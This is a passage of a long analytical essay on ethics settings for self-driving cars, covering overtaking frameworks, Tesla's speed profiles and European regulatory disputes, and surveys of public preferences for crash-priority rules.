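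The researchers then showed the experts a video of a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. The cyclist was going half as fast as the car had been, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. The opposite lane was empty, but no safe passing zone was in sight.

Many of the experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. But only one, the sole expert on the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that it *should* stay there. Several others said it should cross the line and overtake. Some thought that following for a long time would make the cyclist uncomfortable and disrupt the traffic behind. That could itself be dangerous, so safety was a reason to overtake as well as a reason to stay behind.

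Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. The car should always put safety first. If strictly obeying the law would conflict with comfort, efficiency or environmental goals, the car should do what is practical, as long as that is fully safe. Obeying the law should remain the default, with carefully limited exceptions.

The interviews give these guidelines only modest support. The researchers asked the experts what would happen, so opinions about what the car should do came only from those who volunteered them. Several experts also assumed that an impatient human would take over, which is impossible in a car without a steering wheel. The condition that overtaking be "fully safe" leaves the hardest part of the decision unresolved. Driving in the oncoming lane always carries some risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept in order to arrive on time.

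The answer may also depend on the country. One expert expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. A setting such as "overtake when the law allows it" would then make the car drive differently on roads that look the same but are in different countries.

### Scoring the reasons of several people

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these reasons into numbers by adding a supervisor to an ordinary planner. At each moment, the supervisor scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of a road policymaker, a cyclist and the car's driver. If any score falls below 0.7, the car looks for a new path.

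The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score starts to fall after the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. If t is the number of seconds spent that close, the driver's score after the first ten seconds is

e^(−0.2(t − 10)).

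It drops below 0.7 a little under two seconds later.

Suryana and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation of a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car stayed in its lane, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed perfect while the driver's fell to zero and the cyclist's gradually declined. With the supervisor, the driver's low score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The car briefly crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist and reached the goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the overtaking, and all three scores then returned to 1.

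The scores clearly show what prompted the change of plan, but they don't determine the new plan. The planner searches for a path using a formula that adds up penalties for length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and breaking traffic rules. Normally the penalty for entering a forbidden lane is so high that the planner treats the lane as nearly impassable. When the supervisor triggers a new plan, the planner can temporarily reduce that penalty. The person who wrote this step decided that the law should give way to the driver's impatience. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and they leave the method for choosing between plans to later work.

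With these numbers, a car could be more than a metre and a half over the centre line before the policymaker's score fell below 0.7. The cyclist's score, declining at the same rate, would fall below 0.7 when the car came within about 6 metres. A car can hardly overtake on a narrow road without coming closer than that, so the threshold works as an alarm but not as a firm limit.

The driver's score also has a loophole, because it measures how long the car has been close behind the cyclist, not how late the passenger will be. A car that followed 13 metres behind for the whole trip would get a perfect score from all three people, and the passenger would still miss the meeting. Measuring the delay directly could fix this.

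Even so, the framework suggests a practical setting: users could choose how long the car waits behind a cyclist before it considers overtaking. With a limit of a minute instead of ten seconds, the driver's score would not have triggered a new plan in the 35-second test. A time limit is easier to understand than a weight in a cost function, although regulators would still have to decide whether the car may cross a solid line when the time is up.

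### Everyday driving or crashes?

Basl and Behrends write in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that trolley problems have dominated public and academic discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars. Himmelreich argues that mundane situations, such as crossings and left turns, deserve more of the attention.

Part of the argument is that a true trolley case may hardly ever be possible on the road. It requires an unavoidable crash in which the car still has enough control to determine who gets hurt. If the car's systems have failed, it may not be able to steer. If they are working and the car is going slowly, swerving into a wall may only injure the passenger, so the two harms are no longer equal. If the car is going fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it may have no time to do anything useful.

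Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases are about what one person should do, when the real problem is how a society should set rules for people who disagree. This is a good point about method, but it isn't a reason to focus on everyday situations rather than crashes, because people also disagree about everyday matters such as how long cars should wait at crossings.

The more persuasive part is about scale. How one person drives up to a crossing makes little difference to a city, but when a company programs an approach speed, all its cars use it at every similar crossing. A slightly higher speed keeps traffic moving but injures more people over time. How the cars brake and accelerate also affects noise, emissions and wear. Himmelreich mentions that late passengers might be able to pay to get through traffic faster or to override safety features. The company would receive that money, and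 pedestrians would face the extra risk without compensation.

Everyday driving also raises problems that do not arise in trolley cases. In American law, damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost. A manufacturer that wants to limit its costs therefore has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. This difference could result from adjusting the cars' caution to the expected cost of a lawsuit in each area, without anyone programming a preference for rich people's lives.

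The best reply is that cars still need a rule for crashes, however rare they are. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites a calculation by Samuel Schwartz, based on an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case came up only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. The rate is hypothetical, and self-driving cars cover only a small part of that distance today, but the reasoning is sound. Himmelreich accepts in a footnote that rare cases will eventually happen and that developers must program the car to do something when they do.

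The argument about control is also weaker than it looks. The choice between injuring a passenger and killing a pedestrian is important even though the harms are unequal, and risk-based planners routinely handle unequal and uncertain harms. Himmelreich's objection succeeds against the simplified dilemma that philosophers use, but someone must still decide how much risk a passenger should bear for someone else.

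The 2018 paper leaves trolley cases "an important place" and warns only against overstating their importance. In an article for a general audience, Himmelreich went further and called extreme situations "a distraction". The paper's more cautious claim is easier to defend. Everyday settings affect far more trips, and developers can check them against real driving, so they are a better place to start. They also affect how often a car needs a crash rule, because a car that approaches a blind crossing slowly can more often stop in time.

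## What have the settings in cars on sale shown?

A menu in Tesla's driver-assistance software is probably the closest thing to an ethics setting that large numbers of people have used. It lets a driver trade caution for speed, and people outside the car share the extra risk. Tesla doesn't market the menu as an ethics setting, and none of its options mentions pedestrians or cyclists.

The software steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and highways while the driver supervises, which makes it a level 2 system. It is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the United States, and Tesla recently renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

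### From Sloth to Mad Max

American drivers choose from five "speed profiles". The table combines definitions from Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, with release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025).

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes | Few lane changes |
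| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes than Hurry |

The manual gives no figures for any of these speeds. Only the definition of Sloth refers to the speed limit, and in another edition of Tesla's manual the wording is instead "at or below" the limit. The car's speed also depends on posted limits, navigation data, nearby traffic and historical data from other Teslas.

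Sloth is the default setting, so a new owner who wants to go faster has to change it. After that, the car keeps the driver's last choice. Someone who picks Mad Max because they are late for a flight will start the next trip in Mad Max too, unless they remember to change it.

Tesla has offered driving modes that break traffic law before. A test version of its driving software had Chill, Average and Assertive modes, and InsideEVs reported that Average and Assertive let the car go through a stop without halting completely.

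### When drivers lost their own speed cap

Tesla drivers used to have two separate controls, according to an older edition of the manual. One set the driving style (Chill, Standard or Hurry), and the other set a maximum speed, which could be a percentage above the detected speed limit. The maximum limited the car's speed but, according to the manual, didn't determine how urgently it drove. In a trajectory planner's terms, the style worked like a weight and the maximum like a limit.

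Reports disagree about when Tesla removed the second control. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* gives the date as July 2026, but release notes for version 14 of the software show that newer cars had lost the control by October 2025. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) published the notes on 7 October 2025. According to them, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead of the driver's "precise max speed offset".

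The later date may come from Tesla's older cars. About 4 million vehicles with Tesla's previous computer stayed on version 12.6 until a reduced version 14 began to reach them on 29 June 2026, according to Electrek (2026). The notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.3* (2026), dated 29 July, list four profiles for those cars, without Mad Max, and assign the scroll wheel to the profiles. Their owners therefore probably lost the old control that summer, about nine months after other owners.

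Drivers may not have lost all control over maximum speed. A Cybertruck owner who posts as browncowboy found that version 14 would still keep to a maximum set at 50 miles per hour or more. That could help on an icy highway, but not on a street with a limit of 30.

In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), Fred Lambert, the news site's editor, describes showing the system to two friends in Quebec, with the car in Standard. Within two minutes it was doing 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and a police officer pulled them over. With the control that is now missing, Lambert would have capped the car at 15 km/h over the limit. At 65 km/h it would still have broken the law, but its braking distance would have been about 30% shorter, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

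### A style that changes with the software

Owners also complain that the same profile drives differently after an update. In November 2025, a reviewer wrote in Teslarati's *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far* that Hurry would go exactly 10 mph over the limit and no faster, while Standard stayed 4 or 5 mph over. Switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car slow down abruptly. In January 2026, the same outlet posted that Mad Max had driven at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone while the traffic ahead pulled away. In July 2026, Lambert's car drove about 17 mph over the limit in Standard.

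These drivers were on different roads, in different traffic and with different software, so their reports can't show how much any profile changed. Owners have no good way to find out either, because there is no published speed for each profile. Nobody can tell whether a car going 78 km/h in Standard is malfunctioning or doing what Tesla intended.

Tesla has no plans to restore the old maximum speed control. On 3 August 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called such a control "an anti pattern", a software term for a popular solution that does more harm than good. He said Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*.

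This has some merit. A fixed cap can be too low when the surrounding traffic is moving much faster, and a driver who keeps adjusting it is doing work the software could do. The November reviewer disliked the profiles because they seemed to have fixed speeds, and wanted them to follow the traffic more closely.

Owners replied to Elluswamy that they are the ones who pay the fines. One said that Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets if it wanted to choose the speed. Another, in Australia, said that incorrect speed zones were the main reason for switching the system off. Predicting the driver's preferences better would not solve that problem, because the car would still have the wrong speed limit.

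Learned preferences have a deeper weakness as a guide to values, because someone who speeds whenever they are late may not want a car that does the same. A speed cap lets people hold the car to a standard they don't always meet themselves, whereas software that learns from their habits may copy the lapses. A learned preference also wouldn't count as an ethics setting in Soltanzadeh and colleagues' sense, since the car would be adjusting it.

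### American regulators and Mad Max

Tesla first used the name Mad Max for a mode in 2018 and revived it in October 2025. Drivers soon reported that cars in this mode were speeding and rolling through stop signs, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Later that month, NHTSA said that it was seeking information from Tesla about the mode and that the driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Tesla did not answer Reuters' request for comment but reposted a description of the mode that included the line "If you are running late, this is the mode for you", Shepardson reported.

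NHTSA had opened a separate, much larger investigation earlier the same month, covering 2.9 million vehicles with FSD. It began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and then crashed. These figures are for FSD as a whole, not Mad Max alone, so they can't show whether one profile is more dangerous than another.

According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, a third inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles and reached a more advanced stage in March 2026. It concerns how the system performs in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility, so it is also unrelated to the choice of profile.

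Customers were already using Mad Max when the request about it came. This is normal in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and regulators step in if something goes wrong. As a result, outsiders first learned what the mode did from drivers using it on public roads.

In August 2026 police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla that was going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. "I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on," the driver said, using the name of an older Tesla system. The police replied that driver assistance "does not replace the driver". TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* quotes the officer as saying that other drivers had given the same excuse. Neither TechRadar nor SlashGear names the profile, and the claim that the software was driving comes from the driver, so the stop is better evidence of how some owners understand the system than of how any setting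 behaves.

### Europe gets a number

European authorities test a system like this before drivers can use it. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's software in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing, and other countries then recognised the approval. The European version has no Sloth or Mad Max. Nedelea noted at the time, in *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet*, that it came with maximum-speed settings instead.

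Two functions could take the car above the speed limit. With "speed offset", the driver chose a percentage above the detected limit, up to 50%. With "contextual max speed", the software adjusted the maximum to the car's surroundings, including the flow of traffic, so the driver left it to the software whether to exceed the limit and by how much.

A Swedish official wrote in an April email that he was "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed the system to speed, according to Electrek. In a letter dated 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function. It argued that automated systems that systematically break speed limits undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). Estonia was also worried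 about speeding but approved the system because the driver remains responsible.

Both positions are reasonable for a single car. Many drivers already speed, and a driver who sets an offset has at least made a deliberate choice. The Swedish argument is stronger for a fleet. A human who drifts over the limit may slow down near a school, but an offset applies on every road, in every car where someone has set one, until the driver changes it.

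Tesla defended the contextual function with data in *Article 39*, its request for exemptions from the usual European rules. The document describes 708 randomly chosen European driving samples in which the system exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This is decent evidence that the car wasn't speeding past most other drivers. But the samples include only moments when the car was already over the limit, so they don't show how often that happens. Where most people speed, the median speed is also above the limit.

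The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, similarly argued that speeding cars are no guide to the legal limit. It also argued that the driver-set offset broke a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, which forbids systems from letting drivers set a default margin above the limit. ETSC said Tesla's exemption did not cover the offset. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports that the council wanted the EU to reject these speed functions but not the whole system.

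Tesla gave way on most of this in November 2026. The RDW approved an update that cut the largest offset from 50% to 10% and reset it to zero each time the car starts. According to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, the update also turned off other speed-related functions by default, but the regulator did not specify which. Germany had made its support conditional on the lower offset and a new name, as *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa* explains. The reset is well designed because a European driver now has to decide to speed on each trip, whereas an American driver's Mad Max setting carries over to the next one.

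By 5 December 2026 the EU countries had still not voted. Meetings in June and October ended without a vote, and the draft agenda for the next meeting, on 15 December, lists a "possible vote", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would also cancel the existing national approvals. France, long one of the system's critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports. Sweden's vote is harder to predict, because a spokesperson for its Transport Administration said in June that the country would support the system only if Tesla removed the speeding function, and a 10% offset still allows speeding.

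### When the car misreads the limit

In November 2026 several outlets reported that a study had found Teslas speeding and illegally overtaking cyclists. The coverage included *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) and *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026). Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, had driven about 400 kilometres for the study over three days in July, and the results had already made the news in September.

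The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones the group tested, at an average of 44 km/h. In 90% of the zones its screen showed the wrong limit, often 50 km/h, even when the system had just recognised a 30 km/h sign. The group also tested six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. The car didn't show the correct limit in any of them, and the supervising driver had to abort several attempts to overtake. But the group found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and said it often gave way before it had to.

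This was a small test by a campaign group, so the percentages may not hold across Belgium, let alone Europe. Emirates 24/7's *Tesla FSD misreads speed limits, exceeds 30 km/h zones and overtakes cyclists* reports that the RDW promised to consider the findings as part of its monitoring. The RDW had earlier stated in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That sample is far larger, but the statement does not define "relevant", and driving past a school at 44 km/h may not count as an incident if nobody is hurt.

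Auto.cz reports that, according to ETSC, the Belgian testers used neither the speed offset nor contextual max speed, so they had not set the car to exceed the limit. It apparently sped because it had the wrong limit, and an offset calculated as a percentage of that limit would also give the wrong speed. The table shows the highest speed that each offset would allow in a 30 km/h zone.

| Offset | Car has the correct limit (30) | Car has the wrong limit (50) |
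|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 10% | 33 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 50% | 45 km/h | 75 km/h |

A driver who sets no offset in a car that misreads the speed limit sign could go faster than one who sets the old maximum offset of 50% in a car that reads it correctly. Regulators and Tesla spent months negotiating the offsets drivers could set, but in the Belgian test, whether the car read the sign correctly mattered more.

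### A named style or an explicit limit?

Even so, the European offset has a practical advantage over the American profiles. When regulators thought 50% was too much, they could ask for 10%, and anyone with a speedometer can check the result. There is no obvious equivalent request for Mad Max. NHTSA could ask for the mode to be less aggressive, but it would first have to define aggression and then recheck the definition after each update.

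An explicit limit also makes it clearer who chose the car's speed. A driver who sets an offset of 10% has agreed to 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Lambert had agreed only to "Standard" and paid a fine for a speed that nobody in the car had chosen.

Named styles are useful because much of what makes driving considerate, such as when to change lanes or how hard to accelerate, would take dozens of numbers to specify, and few people would want to set them. But the American profiles tie these choices to speed, so no profile suits a driver who wants to change lanes briskly without breaking the speed limit. The pre-2025 software let drivers approximate one by combining Hurry with a low maximum speed.

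The older arrangement therefore looks better than either of its replacements. The style can cover choices that mainly affect comfort, and a limit can protect people outside the car whatever the style. But the limit needs a rule for uncertain cases. The European software already marks uncertain speed limits with a question mark, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. When a 30 km/h sign conflicts with a stored value of 50, the car could use the lower figure until the driver confirms the higher one.

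### Driverless taxis and crash priorities

Passengers in driverless taxis have less say than Tesla drivers over how the car drives. Waymo passengers can choose the destination, change the music and temperature, contact support or ask the car to pull over, but they cannot choose a driving style. Waymo has in effect fixed one setting for its whole fleet. This stops an impatient passenger from putting cyclists at more risk, but it also leaves the balance between speed and caution to a company that earns more when its cars finish trips sooner.

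No carmaker appears to sell a setting for whose life the car should prioritize in a crash. The options in Tesla's manual cover speed profiles, carpool lanes and where to stop at the destination. The manual also says that Full Self-Driving (FSD) disengages when automatic emergency braking operates. A speed profile can therefore affect how fast the car is going when an emergency begins, but the manual doesn't describe it as affecting who is hit.

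The best-known statement from a carmaker about crash priorities came from Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, in 2016. The magazine Car and Driver quoted him as saying that if the car knows it can save one person, it should save the one in the car. News outlets reported that Mercedes would put its passengers ahead of pedestrians. Daimler, then the parent company, disputed this and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

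Part of von Hugo's argument was that sacrificing the passenger might not save the people outside, because nobody knows what will happen after the car swerves. An impartial car would also go straight if swerving was more likely to kill its passenger than going straight was to kill a pedestrian.

But a car usually has more information about its own passengers than about anyone else. Its sensors detect which seats are occupied and who is wearing a seat belt, while a person in the road may be just a shape that the cameras picked up half a second ago. If the car favours the people it can save with the most certainty, it will tend to favour passengers, even though nobody has programmed it to value them more. Daimler's denial doesn't rule this out, because a car can consistently protect the people inside even if its maker refuses to weigh lives.

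## What settings do people say they want?

No crash-priority settings are on sale, so researchers can't observe which one buyers would pick. They have to ask people to imagine the choice, and the answers depend a lot on the question.

Opinion polls entered the debate at the start. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, cited a survey in which 44% of respondents preferred a personalised ethics setting and only 12% thought the manufacturer should fix the standard in advance. Lin's description differs slightly from the poll's question, which asked readers of the robotics website Robohub who should determine how the car responds in Millar's tunnel case, where it must hit a child or kill its passenger. The Open Roboethics initiative's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* gives the full results: 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer.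 Lin left out the lawmakers. Only about 113 people answered, and 93 of them were men.

People who want the passenger to decide don't necessarily want a control in the car. In Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), one reader suggested that people already make a moral choice when they buy one manufacturer's car instead of another's. Most of the reasons readers gave for choosing the passenger were about the freedom to make life-and-death decisions. Readers who favored lawmakers mainly wanted impartial decisions, democratic legitimacy or consistent rules.

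*Choosing Ethics Over Morals* put a similar question to 1,473 students and employees at an American university. Of these, 54.4% wanted the car to learn its owner's personal morals, and 45.6% wanted it to adopt society's ethics. The question was about learned values, not a setting, but the answers suggest that people are split on whose values should count. Once the researchers controlled for factors such as age, sex and general opinion of self-driving cars, respondents' answers had no significant link with their willingness to adopt one.

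### One car for others, another for oneself

In six online studies with a total of 1,928 US residents, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found a different kind of split, between what people approve of and what they would buy. Their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), appears in full in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*.

In the first study, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, as in the tunnel case.

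In another study, respondents imagined riding with a relative and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each of two kinds of car. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them both to minimise casualties. The gap was smaller in a study that didn't mention relatives, where respondents divided 100 points between different crash rules. A rule that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in the respondent's own car.

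Most respondents also disliked the idea of making the sacrifice compulsory. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to ride in a protective car while hoping that everyone else's car minimises casualties. (The prisoner's dilemma argument for mandatory settings starts from the same temptation.) They also warn that they measured opinion when the subject had only just become a public issue, and that the gap might not last.

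The Moral Machine was a later and much larger online experiment, with more than 2 million participants from over 200 countries, according to Dizikes's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* They judged which of two groups a car should spare. Their strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People in a "Western" group of countries cared more about saving the most lives, and people in an "Eastern" group that included Japan cared more about saving pedestrians.

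But the Moral Machine experiment made people choose between the two groups. In a follow-up by other researchers that let people treat the groups equally, about 40% did. The Moral Machine collected opinions about whom to save, and these don't show who should choose the setting or what anyone would buy.

### Britain and Japan

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan directly about buying a driverless car. They told respondents to imagine that in ten years a driverless car would cost the same as a regular car and be safer, and to ignore any worries about privacy or legal liability.

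The researchers then described three programmes. "Save the Most" always saves the greater number of people, "Save the Occupants" always saves the people in the car, and "Save the Pedestrians" always saves the people outside it. Respondents could also pick a car that chooses at random, but few did.

If all cars had to have the same programme, 55.3% of the UK respondents wanted Save the Most, and 54.6% of the Japanese respondents wanted Save the Pedestrians. The same programmes were also the most popular when people chose for their own car. The researchers then asked them to imagine a young relative who would often be in the car, and later one who would often be a pedestrian.

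| Programme people would choose for their own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the Most | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save the Occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save the Occupants, if a young relative is often a passenger | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save the Pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save the Pedestrians, if a young relative is often a pedestrian | 50% | 74.3% |

Imagining a relative in the car changed many respondents' choices. At least a third of the UK respondents must have switched to Save the Occupants when the relative was a child. The Japanese respondents shifted too, which conflicts with an earlier comparison described in *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023), where Americans became more self-protective with family on board but Japanese participants did not.

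These shifts could support a setting that people can change for each trip, since the same child may be a passenger in the morning and a pedestrian in the afternoon. They could equally be a reason to distrust the answers, because most parents have children who both ride in cars and walk near traffic, and a question that mentions only one situation pushes parents towards one answer.

Takaguchi and colleagues also tried to measure how much money the programmes were worth to respondents. Respondents made 36 choices between pairs of cars with different programmes, priced at £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000, or the equivalent in yen. A statistical model then estimated how large a price difference would make up for a change of programme.

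The average UK respondent disliked switching from Save the Most to Save the Occupants as much as paying £3,170 more, and disliked switching to Save the Pedestrians as much as paying £10,700 more. The average Japanese respondent liked switching to Save the Pedestrians as much as a £4,180 discount, but disliked switching to Save the Occupants as much as paying £6,470 more.

The direction of these results is more believable than the amounts. No pair of cars differed in price by more than £8,000, so the £10,700 figure is an extrapolation. The model also implies that 25 UK respondents preferred Save the Pedestrians to Save the Most, although 23.4% of the sample, or about 44 people, had chosen Save the Pedestrians for their own car. Takaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have answered carelessly by the end of a long series of similar questions.

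### The utility paradox

Takaguchi and colleagues also asked how likely people were to buy a driverless car if every such car had the same programme. At the start of the survey, 74% of UK respondents said they were likely to buy one, but this fell to 47% if all cars had to save their occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if all cars had to save pedestrians, even though this was the most popular programme there.

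From this they derive a "utility paradox": a rule meant to minimise deaths in crashes could cause more deaths overall, because it would put people off buying safer cars. Some invented arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose that 100 people would die if everyone drove themselves, that automated cars cut deaths by 90%, and that the share of people who buy one equals their share of the driving. If the share is u, the number of deaths is

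100 × (1 − 0.9u).

At 74% uptake, 33.4 people die. At 47% uptake, 57.7 people die, so the mandate costs about 24 lives.

A better crash rule could not make up for this. At 74% uptake, only 7.4 of the 33.4 deaths involve automated cars, and even a rule that prevented all 7.4 would not offset a fall in uptake to 47%. A rule that prevented a tenth of them would offset a fall of less than one percentage point. If people really would refuse to buy these cars, the paradox is a serious objection to a strict mandate, and it applies to any unpopular rule, including one that favours passengers.

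The evidence is weakest on whether they would refuse. The 74% comes from a question that named no programming, which people answered before they saw the three programmes and the accompanying pictures of crashes. Some of the fall to 47% may therefore come from thinking about crashes in detail, which a car with a choice of settings would also make people do. Takaguchi and colleagues treat the fall as evidence for letting people choose, but they never asked how likely people were to buy a car with an adjustable setting.

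In the same survey, 23.1% of the UK respondents were unwilling to buy any of the three mandated cars, so 76.9% would buy at least one. In Japan the figure was 78.9%. If everyone who would buy a car with a particular mandated programme would also buy one that let them select it, uptake would be close to the original 74% and 82%. This makes the conclusion more plausible than the baseline question alone does.

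However, a mandate also determines how everyone else's car behaves. Someone might buy a car that saves pedestrians if all cars did the same, but feel foolish buying one when the neighbours have set theirs to save the occupants. An adjustable car might also make its owner feel responsible for a death, and the respondents had agreed to ignore liability.

The respondents were online volunteers, and what people say they will buy in ten years is a poor guide to what they will do. The calculation also assumes that people who don't buy an automated car will drive themselves, but they could take a driverless taxi instead. Waymo's passengers already ride without any say in the car's crash priorities, though this doesn't show that they would accept a particular priority if the company announced it.

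Takaguchi and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the paradox that don't require permanent freedom of choice. Governments could subsidise cars with the preferred programme, and it would take perhaps £4,000 per car to move Japanese buyers to Save the Most. Or they could allow personal settings at first and impose a single setting after automated cars have largely replaced human drivers, when a mandate could no longer send many people back to driving themselves.

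### Do buyers care about the crash rule?

A recent study suggests that the crash rule may have little effect on sales when people consider it alongside other features. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 South Koreans to choose between hypothetical cars. The cars differed in whether they protected the driver or pedestrians, who was responsible for an accident, the yearly chance of an accident, whether the algorithm was personalised, and the price.

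Whether the car protected drivers or pedestrians had no significant effect on its appeal. A car was substantially more attractive if it had a lower probability of an accident, or if the manufacturer or software developer was responsible instead of the driver. This weakens the utility paradox, because buyers who don't much mind which crash rule a car follows would have little reason to reject a mandated one.

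It doesn't refute the paradox, though, because an average effect near zero can hide two groups with opposite preferences. Kim and colleagues found that men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. A mandate could still put off one of these groups. Because liability is important, a personal setting that shifted responsibility to the owner might also lose more sales than the freedom to choose would gain.

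### The same car under two names

Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China whether they would buy cars with each of four crash rules. Most (77.4%) would buy a "hybrid" car, which protects its owner whenever the owner is at risk and otherwise saves the larger group of pedestrians. Fewer would buy a car based on Leben's Rawlsian rule (55.7%), a utilitarian car that sacrifices the few to save the many (44.1%), or an "egoist" car that sacrifices pedestrians to protect its owner (41.5%).

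The hybrid never sacrifices the owner, although Sui presents it as a balance between self-sacrifice and minimising harm. It does exactly what Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob does in egoistic mode. In any crash between the owner and pedestrians, the hybrid and the egoist car would behave identically, yet nearly twice as many people would buy the hybrid. One likely reason is that the hybrid's description also mentions saving the many, while the egoist car's mentions only the pedestrians it kills. Respondents also always saw the hybrid last, after considering the drawbacks of the other three.

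A label may also help to explain an unusual result from Australia. In 2021, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues showed 516 people six crashes and explained the legal position in each (*People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*). Besides the possible outcomes, respondents could choose an "Objective Decision System", which picks an outcome at random. This was the most popular answer in five of the six crashes, and more than half chose it in four. Takaguchi and colleagues offered much the same option under the name "Random choice", and hardly anyone wanted it.

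Besides the name, the task also differed. The Australians were judging individual crashes, while the British and Japanese respondents were choosing a programme for a car. But an "objective" system sounds fairer than a random one, and it gives people a respectable way to avoid deciding who dies. The exception fits this explanation. When the car could avoid killing anyone by seriously injuring a helmeted motorcyclist, more people chose that than the random system.

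Many people chose the random option, which makes the other answers easy to misread. In one scenario, a car with failed brakes could drive off a cliff and kill its passenger or swerve into a bystander. Rafiee and colleagues report that 66.5% preferred the cliff, but that figure excludes everyone who chose the random option. About 30% of the whole sample chose the cliff.

In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Rafiee bases a proposed policy on these answers. The car should injure someone rather than kill someone, direct harm towards those who caused the danger, and avoid actively killing people. It should choose at random only when these principles don't determine what to do. Under this policy, a car would kill three passengers to spare one pedestrian who is crossing legally. For that crash, most survey respondents chose the random system, and the rest were about evenly divided. The survey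 therefore doesn't show that Australians want this policy, though the policy may be defensible on other grounds.

### What a designer can learn from the answers

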